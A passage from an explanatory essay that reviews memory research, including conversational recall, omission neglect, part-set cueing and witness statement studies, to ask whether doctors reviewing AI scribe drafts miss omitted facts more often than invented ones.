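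Forgetting is fastest at first and then slows, and people remember the broad outline of a conversation longer than its details, as Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin point out. This supports the advice to review a note on the same day, but a doctor who waits until the evening may already have forgotten much of what she will eventually forget.

Researchers disagree about whether memories also become less accurate. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin conclude that delay has little effect on accuracy, because people leave out what they are no longer sure of. But Stafford and colleagues found that after a month their participants were less accurate and made more inferences. In Ross and Sicoly's study, only 56 percent of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were inferences that nobody had said aloud and information the participants had read before the conversation.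 The second kind of error is worrying for medicine because doctors often read the patient's record before a visit. If Dr. Lee saw the blood pressure pills on a medication list that morning, she might later remember Ortiz saying that she takes them.

### Their own words and their partner's

Which omissions Dr. Lee can catch may depend on whether she said or heard the missing words. Ortiz said line 4, and she only heard it. Several experiments have found that people recall their own words better than their partner's, perhaps because producing a sentence takes more mental effort than hearing it. Others have found no difference or the reverse. Benoit and Benoit (1988), for example, tested people after seven minutes and found slightly better recall of the partner's statements.

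| Study | Delay | Own words recalled | Partner's words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Sicoly | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Benoit and Benoit | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| *MEMCONS* | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | About 20 minutes | 29.8% | 22.9% |

Participants in both of Stafford's studies also recalled more of their partner's words than their own, as Humphreys (2003) notes in *Understanding Differences in Conversational Memory*. Miller and colleagues proposed in 1996 that this happens because people getting to know each other find some of their own remarks too trivial to report. If so, they may remember these remarks but not write them down. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because participants in the 2024 study also made small talk but recalled more of their own words.

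On balance, the evidence suggests that people remember their own words better than other people's. *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall* (Diachek and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) found this advantage again among 59 pairs. It also appears in experiments that test recognition, where people don't have to decide what is worth reporting. But the advantage is modest. In the 2024 study it was seven percentage points, much smaller than the differences between individuals.

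If people also remember their own words better in clinics, doctors will be somewhat worse at restoring a patient's missing statements than their own. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues found that clinicians' notes were more likely to cover a psychosocial matter if the clinician had raised it. That would fit this pattern, but clinicians may also have thought the topics they chose were more important. Patients would be worse at restoring what the doctor said, so Ortiz would be more likely than Dr. Lee to notice that the pills are missing, but less likely to notice a missing warning about ibuprofen.

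### From small talk to a medical visit

Counting idea units is a poor way to measure whether a reviewer remembers what they need to, because "Oh damn" counts as much as a drug allergy. In *A Method for Assessing Therapists Recall of In-Session Events*, Wynne and colleagues (1994) compared 15 licensed psychologists' recall of a real therapy session with transcripts, and distinguished main ideas from supporting ones. The experiments with students and strangers mostly give one overall percentage, which could hide good memory for the main points.

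Even if all idea units were equally memorable, people would remember something about more than 23 percent of the points. Ortiz's answer about her pills has three units. If Dr. Lee had a 22.9 percent chance of recalling each one, independently of the others, she would recall at least one 54 percent of the time. People probably tend to recall parts of the same answer together, so the real figure would be between 23 and 54 percent.

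Important points may also be more memorable than trivial ones, but the evidence for this is indirect. According to Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, people remember jokes, out-of-place remarks and sexually explicit comments better than mundane content. Such remarks stand out, but they don't necessarily matter to a diagnosis. Dr. Lee might remember a sister's stroke at 60 all day. The next doctor needs to know that a patient has stopped taking her pills, but Dr. Lee might forget this if several patients did the same that week.

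Diachek and Brown-Schmidt found that people were more likely to recall remarks that contained an "um" or "uh," or that came with an "ok" or "yeah." Ortiz's hesitation before she admits to stopping her pills might therefore help Dr. Lee remember the admission. Disagreement made no difference to recall in their study, and Humphreys got a similar result when she compared friendly conversations with ones in which the partners disagreed. She also studied 144 pairs of close friends or strangers, and the strangers recalled proportionately more. So a doctor won't necessarily remember a visit better because she has known the patient for years.

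Participants in the 2024 study also recalled ideas from early in a conversation better than later ones. Medical visits often end with the plan, as Ortiz's does, so the doctor might remember the instructions less well than the symptoms. But the doctor usually makes the plan herself and can partly work it out again from the diagnosis. That would help her recall a standard prescription more than an unusual request, such as asking a patient to phone in her readings.

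People also tend to recall ideas in the order they came up. Evans, Polyn and colleagues, in *The organization of memory for conversation*, had pairs talk for 15 minutes about six topics and recall the conversation after 20 minutes, about four days and about ten days. After recalling one idea, people were especially likely to recall the one that had followed it in the conversation, and this tendency was strongest at the first test. AI scribes usually rearrange a visit under headings, so their notes might give the doctor fewer of these sequences to follow than a summary in the original order would. Nobody seems to have tested this with notes.

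Clinicians may do better than the participants in these experiments because they listen for particular facts, know which answers would change the treatment, and expect to need the information later. Participants in the 2024 study did not expect a test. Stafford and colleagues found that participants' expectations about a memory test affected how much information they reported and what kind. Clinicians also ask many of the same questions at every visit, which gives them a structure for organizing the answers.

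That routine also makes visits easier to confuse, because they resemble one another. The participants in the 2024 study had to keep three conversations apart, each on a different suggested topic and with a different pair of speakers. A doctor who reviews her notes in the evening has a full day of visits to keep apart, and several of the patients may have had headaches or high blood pressure. We can learn little about this kind of confusion from the laboratory figures.

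Evidence from another profession suggests that expertise does not guarantee a complete account. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a study by Lamb and colleagues (2000) of experienced investigators who interviewed children about possible sexual abuse. Compared with the audio, the investigators' notes, which were meant to be verbatim, lacked 25 percent of the relevant details the children had given, but contained almost nothing invented. The notes also left out 57 percent of the investigators' own utterances, including questions that had prompted the children's answers.

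These investigators had two advantages over Dr. Lee, since they wrote during the interview and the count included only details relevant to the case. They still missed a quarter of those details. This doesn't measure memory directly, because some of the loss must come from the difficulty of writing while listening, but it is some evidence against the idea that professionals miss only trivia. Physicians' notes don't measure memory directly either, since a finding can be missing because the physician forgot it, ran out of time or thought it unimportant.

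### When the doctor no longer writes the note

An AI scribe might also change how much the doctor remembers. Before scribes, she had to recall the visit to write it up, often soon after the patient left. *MEMCONS* gives some idea of how writing such an account affects later recall. The title is short for "memoranda of conversation," the accounts that officials write after important meetings. In each of 21 pairs, one partner wrote an account shortly after their conversation and the other did not. A week later, both recalled the conversation aloud.

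The accounts written on the day of the conversation contained 24 percent of its idea units and were 91 percent accurate, according to a Vanderbilt University article by Somers (2023), *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*. A week later, the writers recalled 18 percent of the idea units and their partners recalled 13 percent, with equal accuracy. Both members of a pair recalled the same unit only 4.7 percent of the time.

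The writers recalled 46 percent of the ideas they had written down and only 9 percent of those they hadn't. But people presumably write down what they remember best and would have recalled much of it anyway, so the difference of five percentage points between the writers and their partners is a fairer measure of the benefit of writing. That gain is modest in absolute terms, though it means the writers recalled well over a third more than their partners.

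With an AI scribe, Dr. Lee is more like the partner who wrote nothing. Reading the draft may refresh her memory of what is in it, but it doesn't require her to recall the visit herself. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that writing is "probably more cognitively active than reading over a draft." Typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of questions he had not asked. His impression and the reports of clinicians who don't recognize their own notes or remember the patient are consistent with the experiment, but they are anecdotes and add little to its evidence.

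In an online experiment in *Snap & Write*, people remembered lectures slightly better when they took notes, with average scores of 0.26 compared with 0.22. Photographing the content made no significant difference (0.25 compared with 0.23). Taking a photo is a reasonable analogy for using a scribe, because both create a record with hardly any mental effort. If the analogy holds, doctors who switch to a scribe lose the small memory benefit of taking notes, but using the scribe does not harm their memory further.

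In a card-game experiment, players had to remember where matching cards lay, and half of them could take notes beforehand. The results suggested that note-taking made people more forgetful because they expected to consult their notes later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Taking Notes May Impede Your Ability to Remember Stuff*. This does not contradict *MEMCONS*, because the card players copied down what was in front of them, while the people in *MEMCONS* had to recall a conversation that was over. But a doctor who trusts the scribe to keep the details could forget them for the same reason as the card players.

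The software could also improve the doctor's memory. A doctor who types during a visit divides her attention, as did the overhearers who played chess, and they recalled only about half as much as the addressees. Part of that gap came from not being in the conversation, so distraction alone would have a smaller effect. A doctor who can look at Ortiz instead of a screen may take in more of what Ortiz says, which could make up for some or all of the practice the doctor loses by not writing the note. No experiment seems to have compared doctors' recall of visits with and without a scribe, so the net effect is unknown.

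## Why might a missing point be harder to notice than an invented one?

Dr. Lee needs only recognition to catch the invented referral in her draft, but she needs free recall to catch the missing answer about the pills. Once she recalls the answer, she still has to check the draft for it, notice that it isn't there, and decide that it matters enough to add. If she misses any of these steps, the answer stays out of the note.

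This gives some reason to expect reviewers to miss more omissions than fabrications. Experiments on how people notice absent things mostly support the idea, but nearly all used pictures, symbols or written text instead of conversations, and in some the difference shrank or reversed.

### A simple model

The argument can be written as two products:

- Omission detection = recall × search × judged importance
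- Fabrication detection = attention × (1 − false recognition)

Each factor is a probability. Recall is the chance that the reviewer thinks of the missing point. Search is the chance that she then checks the draft and correctly concludes that the point isn't there. Judged importance is the chance that she decides it belongs. Attention is the chance that she properly reads the invented sentence. False recognition is the chance that she then wrongly accepts it as something that was said.

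The model is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured all five factors in people checking AI summaries. Recall can reasonably start at 0.23, because listeners in the experiment by Brown-Schmidt and colleagues recalled about 23 percent of what their partner told them. The other values are guesses. Suppose that Dr. Lee reads and searches carefully (0.9 for both attention and search), thinks every missing point belongs in the note (1), and falsely recognizes three in ten fabrications (0.3). She then catches about 21 percent of the omissions (0.23 × 0.9 × 1) and 63 percent of the fabrications (0.9 × 0.7).

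Other inputs give quite different results:

| Situation | Omissions caught | Fabrications caught |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.23 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.21 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| She thinks only half the missing points belong | 0.23 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| She skims the draft | 0.23 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Any part of a three-part answer is enough | 0.54 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.49 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
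| Memorable omission, plausible invention | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Very memorable omission, very plausible invention | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

If the reviewer searches as carefully as she reads, search and attention cancel out, and omissions are harder to catch whenever recall × judged importance is less than 1 − false recognition. If she thinks every missing point belongs in the summary, omissions stop being harder to catch once recall and false recognition add up to 1. That could happen because she remembers the visit very well, because the inventions are very convincing, or through some of both.

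The size of the gap depends heavily on the recall figure. The row on three-part answers uses 0.54, the upper limit calculated earlier for recalling at least one part of Ortiz's answer, and that change alone removes two thirds of the gap.

Whether an omission counts as an error depends on how important the missing point is judged to be, while a false statement is wrong however minor it is, although a busy doctor may let a harmless one stand. Omissions are therefore more open to argument, as they were for the panel in the census by Fox and colleagues.

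The 0.23 figure is an average, so if doctors remember important points and forget trivial ones, it is too low for the omissions that matter most. In at least one experiment, physicians missed both kinds of error about equally often. The model can reproduce that result only with inputs far from the starting values.

### Details added and details removed

*Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) compares the two kinds of change in text most directly. Thirty-two students read accounts of six routine activities, such as making a meal at home or going on vacation by car. The accounts appeared on a screen one action at a time. Some actions were general, such as "She poured the beverages," and others included a detail, such as "She poured the milk."

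Half the students took a memory test after ten minutes of number puzzles, and the other half took it a week later. In the test, the students saw every action again and judged whether it was the same or changed. Maki had changed half of the actions, either by adding a detail to a general action or by removing one from a detailed action. The students knew to expect both kinds of change.

| Test | Added details noticed | Removed details noticed |
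|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | 85% | 61% |
| After a week | 72% | 34% |

The 34 percent overstates how well the students noticed missing details. After a week, they also reported changes in 39 percent of the detailed actions that had not changed, so they did no better than guessing. They could still detect additions, since they reported changes in 72 percent of the general actions that had gained a detail and only 26 percent of those that hadn't.

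The gap after ten minutes is narrower than in the model's starting case, perhaps partly because the students never had to recall an action without a cue. The sentence "She poured the beverages" could still remind them that there had been a particular drink. When a summary drops Ortiz's whole answer, it may contain no sentence that would remind Dr. Lee of it.

Maki's second experiment suggests that failure to recall isn't the full explanation. Another 32 students saw the general and detailed versions of each action side by side and chose the one they had read. If they had missed the deletions only because they couldn't recall the detail, seeing it should have eliminated the difference. Instead, the difference shrank but remained:

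| Test | Correct when the original was general | Correct when the original had a detail |
|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | 88 to 95% | 76 to 85% |
| After a week | 71 to 84% | 52 to 55% |

(The lower figure in each pair is for details that people would expect, such as milk, and the higher is for unexpected ones, such as champagne. Guessing would give 50 percent.)

Maki proposes that the students stored each action in a general form and then judged the test sentences by whether they were true. Someone who poured the milk did pour the beverages, so a sentence that leaves out the detail is still true. But "She poured the champagne" is probably false if the account mentioned only beverages. Familiarity would explain the results about as well, because reading about milk also makes the general idea of pouring drinks familiar, while the champagne is new. Maki doesn't choose between the two explanations.

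The draft's sentence about Ortiz's ibuprofen is true and familiar whether or not the draft mentions her other pills. A doctor who checks whether each sentence in the note is right could therefore approve an incomplete account of her medication without misjudging any of them.

Experiments with pictures have found similar results, but not consistently. Maki describes experiments in which Agostinelli and colleagues (1986) showed people line drawings of objects and later tested them on versions with a feature, such as a car's bumper, added or removed. People noticed the additions more often. Seeing the original drawings more times made them better at detecting additions, but even after six viewings they detected deletions no better than chance.

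In a second experiment, the researchers told people what the test would involve, showed them only one object and tested them very soon afterwards. People now generally noticed deletions more often than additions, as the researchers had predicted. They thought that people normally start from the picture in front of them and check its features against memory, so nothing prompts them to think of a missing feature. They expected that people who had the original fresh in mind and knew what the test involved could instead start from memory and check it against the picture.

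A doctor's check is closer to the first experiment if she reads the draft from top to bottom a few hours after the visit, and closer to the second if she reads it right after the visit and already knows which points she wants to find. How much harder omissions are to notice than inventions may therefore depend partly on how she checks the draft.

The results of picture experiments also vary with what changes. Mondy and Coltheart note in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes* that some researchers found deletions easier to identify than additions when part of an object changed in a drawn scene, while others found additions easier when whole objects changed. So the advantage for additions isn't a general rule of perception, and Maki's results are a better guide to text than any of the picture experiments.

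### Learning from what is absent

People are also slow to learn that the absence of something can be informative. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and they first observed it in pigeons. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the best-known experiment with humans, by Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980). Participants saw a series of cards, each with four symbols, guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned whether they were right. For some participants, a card was good if it had a particular symbol, such as a triangle. They needed 17.8 cards on average to work out the rule. For others, a card was good if that symbol was missing, and they needed an average of 62.9.

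One explanation Rassin lists is much like the argument about summaries. A person only has to recognize a symbol that is present, but to identify an absent one they have to recall which symbols were on earlier cards. He adds that nobody has tested any of the explanations.

Rassin's own test produced a much smaller effect. He gave 82 students ten one-page puzzles. Each page had ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat, and the students had to work out what predicted the cat. The answer was the presence of a symbol in five puzzles and the absence of one in the other five. On average, the students solved 2.93 of the presence puzzles and 2.52 of the absence puzzles. Forty percent did better on presence, 40 percent did equally well on both, and 20 percent did better on absence.

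The effect may have been small because all the groups appeared on the same page, so the students could look back instead of remembering. That would support the recall explanation, but the two experiments also measured success differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the recall explanation is right, a reviewer with a transcript should have much less trouble noticing omissions than one who relies on memory.

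When Rassin tested 66 students twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.34. A clinic therefore could not easily use such a test to find reviewers who are good at noticing gaps.

Warnings may help a little. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (Rassin, 2014), the effect was smaller when people were told that the solution might lie in something absent. But a warning is less useful to someone who can't remember what is missing. Maki's students were warned, with examples, and still missed 39 percent of the deletions after ten minutes.

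Even a reviewer who suspects an omission may hesitate to act on it. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a set of experiments on visual perception, included a task in which people judged whether a striped pattern was present. When they reported it absent, they were on average 20 percent less confident than when they reported it present, and they took a median of 124 milliseconds longer. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. Looking for a pattern on a screen is very different from checking a medical note. But if the same holds for memory, Dr. Lee will be less sure that something is missing from the draft than that something in it is wrong, and she may let the omission go. The model would then need another factor for the chance that she trusts her judgment.

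### When a list looks complete

A neat structure can make an omission harder to notice. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 using a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems.

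Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw one without those for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Each student estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

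If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems." The last column below shows what they should then have assigned to that category, based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
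| Students, no battery, fuel or other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches that remained. For example, the share they assigned to the battery rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent when the tree had no ignition branch. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

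Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but in their data expertise seems to have helped. Of the share that should have moved into "all other problems," the mechanics moved about 41 percent and the students with the same tree about 16 percent. Only 16 mechanics saw the incomplete tree and 13 the full one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

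The experiment is hard to apply directly to summaries because nobody asked the participants what was missing. They had to divide 100 failures among the boxes they were shown, and some may have just spread the numbers around. A student who gave too little to "all other problems" might have named the ignition at once if asked what else could go wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about whether people sense, unprompted, that a list is incomplete than about whether they can complete it. It still matters for summaries, because a reviewer with a tidy draft often has to sense a gap without being told there is one.

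Consumer researchers call a similar tendency omission neglect. Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and others found that people who read about only a few features of a product often form firm opinions of it, as if the description covered everything important. People are better at noticing missing information if they know the type of product well, or if they can compare the product with one that is described more fully.

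Knowing what a good description contains should likewise help a doctor more than a patient. Dr. Lee knows that a note on high blood pressure ought to cover medication, while Ortiz may think the draft looks thorough. Shoppers, though, never had the missing information, whereas Dr. Lee and Ortiz were both in the room when Ortiz gave it. The research on products therefore covers only whether people sense that something is missing, and offers little evidence about how likely they are to remember what it was.

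### How reading the draft could affect recall

Reading part of a conversation can change how much of the rest the reviewer remembers, but in the model so far, her recall is fixed before she opens the draft.

The points a summary includes may make the missing ones harder to recall. In 1968, Norman Slamecka tested whether seeing part of a list of words helps people remember the rest. After people had learned a list, he gave some of them part of it as a hint and asked for the remaining words. They tended to recall fewer of those words than people who had no hints. Psychologists call this part-set cueing. One explanation is that the hints disrupt the order in which a person would otherwise have gone through the list. Another is that the words on the page keep coming to mind in place of the missing ones.

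An AI summary contains many hints of this kind. If Dr. Lee had tried to remember the visit before opening the draft, remembering the ibuprofen might have reminded her of the question about the pills, because one followed the other in the conversation. When she reads the draft, she goes from the ibuprofen to the blood pressure reading, which comes next in the text.

The effect weakens or disappears when the hints come in the original order and people recall the material in that order too. AI scribes usually rearrange a visit under headings, so this exception usually won't apply to them. Later experiments have found that hints can help when a long time has passed or when people's surroundings or state of mind have changed, perhaps because the hints take them back to the original situation. The draft may therefore harm recall more for a doctor who opens it a minute after the visit than for one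 who opens it a week later and remembers almost nothing without it.

Recalling some things can also make related things harder to recall. In the usual experiment on *retrieval-induced forgetting*, people study words in several categories, such as fruits and drinks, and then practice recalling some of the fruits. Later they remember the unpracticed fruits less well than the drinks, none of which they practiced.

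Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst showed in 2007 that this can happen to a listener. After hearing someone recall part of some material aloud, listeners had more trouble remembering related material the speaker had left out than unrelated material the speaker hadn't mentioned. The effect appeared when listeners had to judge whether the speaker was accurate, but not when they judged only how fluently the speaker talked. It also appeared when people discussed a story freely. The researchers concluded that listeners who follow the content closely recall it silently along with the speaker, and so suppress the same related material.

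A reviewer also judges whether an account is accurate. To confirm that Ortiz takes ibuprofen on most days, Dr. Lee may think back to that part of the visit, which could make it harder for her to recall what Ortiz said about her other pills. If so, the doctors who check each sentence most carefully would be the most prone to this forgetting. A doctor who only skims the note would be less prone to it, because seeing the material again usually causes much less forgetting than recalling it.

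This mechanism is possible, but how much it matters in practice is an open question. The effect is usually moderate, and experimenters don't always find it. It tends to be weaker when people have connected the items in a meaningful way, as a doctor would connect Ortiz's missed pills with her high reading. In some experiments the forgetting was gone within a day, and in others it lasted longer. The experiments usually use word lists and short stories, and nobody appears to have tested whether reading an AI summary makes people forget what it omits. Part-set cueing and retrieval-induced forgetting are reasons to think 0.23 could be too high for a point missing from the draft, but they don't justify any particular lower number.

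### When an invention is harder to catch

The argument that omissions are harder to notice than inventions depends on the assumption that people can usually tell when an invented sentence is new to them. That assumption is weakest for the inventions AI scribes are likely to produce.

Routine activities follow what psychologists call a *script*, a standard sequence of actions that everyone familiar with the activity expects. Maki describes research by Graesser and colleagues in which people read about events such as a restaurant visit. Later they couldn't tell whether the text had included a highly typical action, such as ordering a meal, and they often accepted typical actions that weren't in the text. They did fairly well with less typical actions, such as buying mints.

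Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found much the same in 1979, with stories that included visits to a doctor. Readers remembered standard steps that the stories had skipped, and they made more of these errors in recall when they had also read other stories with a similar pattern, such as a visit to a dentist. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day has many similar visits that could be confused with one another.

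Suppose the draft had Dr. Lee telling Ortiz to come back if the headaches got worse, instead of referring Ortiz to a neurologist. Dr. Lee gives that advice to nearly everyone, so it would seem familiar whether or not she said it this time, and she might even think she remembered saying it. She would be more likely to notice an invented referral, since she refers few patients with headaches and would expect to remember it.

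In Maki's study, students failed to notice an added detail about a third of the time if it was one they would expect, but only 12 percent of the time if it was unexpected. With these rates and attention set at 0.9, a reviewer in the model would catch about 60 percent of expected inventions and 79 percent of unexpected ones, compared with 21 percent of omissions.

But those inventions were details, and Graesser's results suggest that whole typical actions are harder to reject. On the test after ten minutes, Maki's students correctly accepted 74 percent of the unchanged actions. A reviewer who accepts true statements at that rate, and can't tell a typical invention from a true statement, will also accept 74 percent of the typical inventions. She then catches only 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.23 of them, which nearly closes the gap. So the starting values may be quite wrong for typical inventions, even if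 they are about right for odd ones.

Sentences that make sense are also less likely to attract attention. In an experiment by Bharucha and colleagues that Maki describes, people read pairs of sentences, such as one in which a waiter led Dave to a table and one about a menu written in French. They were much better at noticing a change when a later version replaced the menu with a treaty than when a strange pair became a sensible one. A language model seldom invents anything as strange as the treaty, and most of its inventions are things a doctor might well have said.

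Dr. Lee has an advantage over all these readers because she took part in the conversation. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants recognized what someone had said better than strangers who watched or listened to a recording of the conversation. Because people remember their own words better than other people's, Dr. Lee might also be harder to fool about her own advice than about an answer the draft attributes to Ortiz, but the experiments don't show whether this holds for advice she gives every day.

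The same familiarity with routine can make some omissions easier to catch. Dr. Lee doesn't need to remember anything about Ortiz to know that a note on high blood pressure should include whether the patient is taking her medication. If she notices that this is missing from the draft, she can try to recall the answer, which is easier than recalling the whole visit. This works best for standard topics. Maki found that students were no better at noticing the removal of unexpected details than of expected ones.

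Headings could help in a similar way. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone found that people recalled many more words from a list when they saw the names of the words' categories. A heading such as "Medication" names a category, so it may help Dr. Lee remember the pills, but the sentence about ibuprofen beneath it is the kind of partial hint that Slamecka found useless or harmful. The fault tree study also supports naming categories. Students who saw a branch for the ignition system attributed 14.4 percent of failures to it, while those who didn't see one mostly forgot to allow for it.

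How well a heading exposes an omission probably depends on what is written under it. Dr. Lee would almost certainly notice a blank space under "Blood pressure medication." But if the heading is "Medication" and the entry is "Ibuprofen on most days," the section looks finished even if the blood pressure medication is missing. Headings can also only remind her of topics the template's designers thought to include, and they are unlikely to have included how often Ortiz has been thinking about her sister's stroke.

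## Do people notice changes to a record of their own words?

Maki's students checked a text that somebody else had written. Forensic psychologists have tested situations closer to Dr. Lee's. They asked people for an account of something they had seen or done, secretly altered it, and then gave it back to them. Participants noticed from 9 to 89 percent of the changes, depending on the delay, whether they read or heard the record, and what the researchers counted as noticing. Very few of the changes were deletions, so the results apply better to distorted facts than to omissions.

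Most of these researchers were interested in police work, where an officer often writes the statement that a witness signs. The officer may misunderstand the witness or change the statement on purpose. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* gives the example of the Hillsborough stadium disaster in England, after which police deliberately altered 164 testimonies.

The method comes from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes the first experiment. Participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. But a slight preference between two strangers'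 faces is easy to forget, and people might be more likely to notice a change to their own account of a crime.

### Statements about a film

In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed 101 people, nearly all students, a short film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop. The participants typed up what they had seen, then saved and printed the file. An experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the file. The victim's fuller figure became normal, a bystander's brown hair became red, the attacker pushed the victim to the ground instead of into the bus stop, and the scene moved to a parking lot.

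One group saw the altered statement within half an hour, another after 48 hours and a third after about a month. They read it and then answered ten questions about it, up to four of which were about altered details. For example, the interviewer said the statement described the victim as being of normal weight, and asked for an estimate in kilograms. Nobody had told the participants to look for errors, but these questions drew their attention to the changed details. After the interview, they learned that some people had received altered statements and could name any changes they suspected.

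| Delay | Noticed while reading or in the interview | Including changes named afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 61 of 82 (74%) | 73 of 82 (89%) |
| 48 hours | 81 of 108 (75%) | 95 of 108 (88%) |
| About a month | 29 of 78 (37%) | 42 of 78 (54%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 36 to 52 percent for the last row, slightly less than the counts in its results.)

The drop after a month is partly due to a change in the materials. In the first two experiments, participants caught the parking lot change 52 times out of 56. For the third, the team replaced it with a change in which the bystanders walked away with their bicycles instead of riding them, and participants caught that only 2 times out of 20. For the three changes used in every experiment, the overall detection rates work out at 90, 84 and 69 percent. Delay still had a statistically significant effect on these three, but which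 detail had changed clearly mattered too.

Across the three experiments, participants wrongly suspected only 23 of the roughly 600 unaltered details that interviewers asked them about.

In several ways this was an easier test than Dr. Lee's. The team could alter only details that a participant had written down, so it had to drop about a third of the planned changes. More than 97 percent of the details were correct before the team altered them. The participants had therefore seen, remembered and written down these details, while Dr. Lee may have barely taken in a fact that the scribe gets wrong. Writing the statement probably also helped them remember it, as it helped the people in *MEMCONS*. But Dr. Lee's test is easier in one way, because Dr. Lee knows that drafts can contain errors and the participants had no reason to expect any.

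### Reading a statement and hearing it

In an experiment by Christianson and colleagues (2007), researchers questioned people about a mock crime and made six changes while transcribing their answers. They then asked the participants to search the statement for mistakes. According to Sagana and colleagues, participants who read the statement aloud found 71.6 percent of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found only 15 percent.

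A listener can't slow down or go back to a sentence, and may be reluctant to interrupt. If the same holds in a clinic, a doctor will learn much less about the summary's accuracy by reading it aloud to Ortiz than by handing it to her.

*Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* (Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues, 2016) reports the lowest detection rate in this research, and listening may also help explain it. Ninety people walked around a university building for 15 minutes, during which they either put an envelope in a staff pigeonhole or stole one from it. Afterwards, they wrote an alibi. About three days later, the experimenter read each person six passages from their alibi, three of them altered, and asked a question about each passage. Participants objected to 25 of the 270 changes, or 9.3 percent. Seventy participants objected to none.

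The delay was only about a day longer than in Sagana's second experiment, so it can hardly explain a drop from 75 to 9 percent. The alibis also described an uneventful walk, which is less memorable than an assault, and some participants had reasons to keep quiet.

In the third of these experiments, reported in *Memory distrust and acceptance of misinformation* (2010), van Bergen and colleagues showed 80 people from the general public a video of an armed robbery and asked them to describe it half an hour later. Either one day or two weeks later, participants saw their statements again, with five pieces of misinformation in them. Sagana and colleagues put the detection rates at 55 percent after a day and 27.5 percent after two weeks. People who distrusted their own memory accepted more of the misinformation. A doctor who thinks the software's record is more reliable than her memory might also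 accept more of its errors.

### Replaced, added or deleted

The experiments didn't all use the same kinds of changes:

| Experiment | Kind of change | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sagana and colleagues, within 48 hours | Replaced details | 74 to 89% |
| Sagana and colleagues, after a month | Replaced details | 37 to 54% |
| Christianson and colleagues, read by the participant | Six changes of unspecified kind | 71.6% |
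| Christianson and colleagues, heard by the participant | Six changes of unspecified kind | 15% |
| van Bergen and colleagues, after a day | Replaced and added details | 55% |
| van Bergen and colleagues, after two weeks | Replaced and added details | 27.5% |
| Sauerland and colleagues, after about three days | 217 replaced, 43 added and 10 deleted details | 9 to 31% |

(Where there is a range, the lower figure is for changes people noticed at the time, and the higher one includes those they named later.)

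A replaced detail in these statements is like a distorted fact in a summary, so we could use Sagana's rates to get some idea of whether Dr. Lee would notice a blood pressure of 185 over 94 in place of 158 over 94. We can learn nothing from them about the missing pills, and little about the invented referral, because the team added nothing to the statements.

Van Bergen's and Sauerland's experiments both included completely new elements, but neither has a separate detection rate for them. The lower rates in van Bergen's experiment don't show that additions are harder to notice than replacements, because her participants were members of the public rather than students and had given their statements to someone else to transcribe.

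These experiments included almost no deletions. Sauerland's team made ten, which were as small as cutting "blonde, curly hair" to "blonde hair," and gave no separate detection rate for them. None of the experiments tested whether people notice that a whole point is missing, such as Ortiz's answer about her pills. The interview method suits such a test poorly because an interviewer can't ask about a deleted point without revealing it. So the prediction that reviewers miss more omissions than fabrications remains untested for records of people's own words.

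### Noticing without objecting

Some people may notice an error and not object to it. Sauerland and colleagues' participants objected to 25 of the 270 changes to their alibis during the interview. When a questionnaire later told them that their alibis might contain changes and asked which passages were false, they identified 84. They wrongly picked only nine unaltered passages, so guessing can't explain most of the increase. Either they had noticed the other 59 changes during the interview and said nothing, or they recognized them only after reading that there might be changes.

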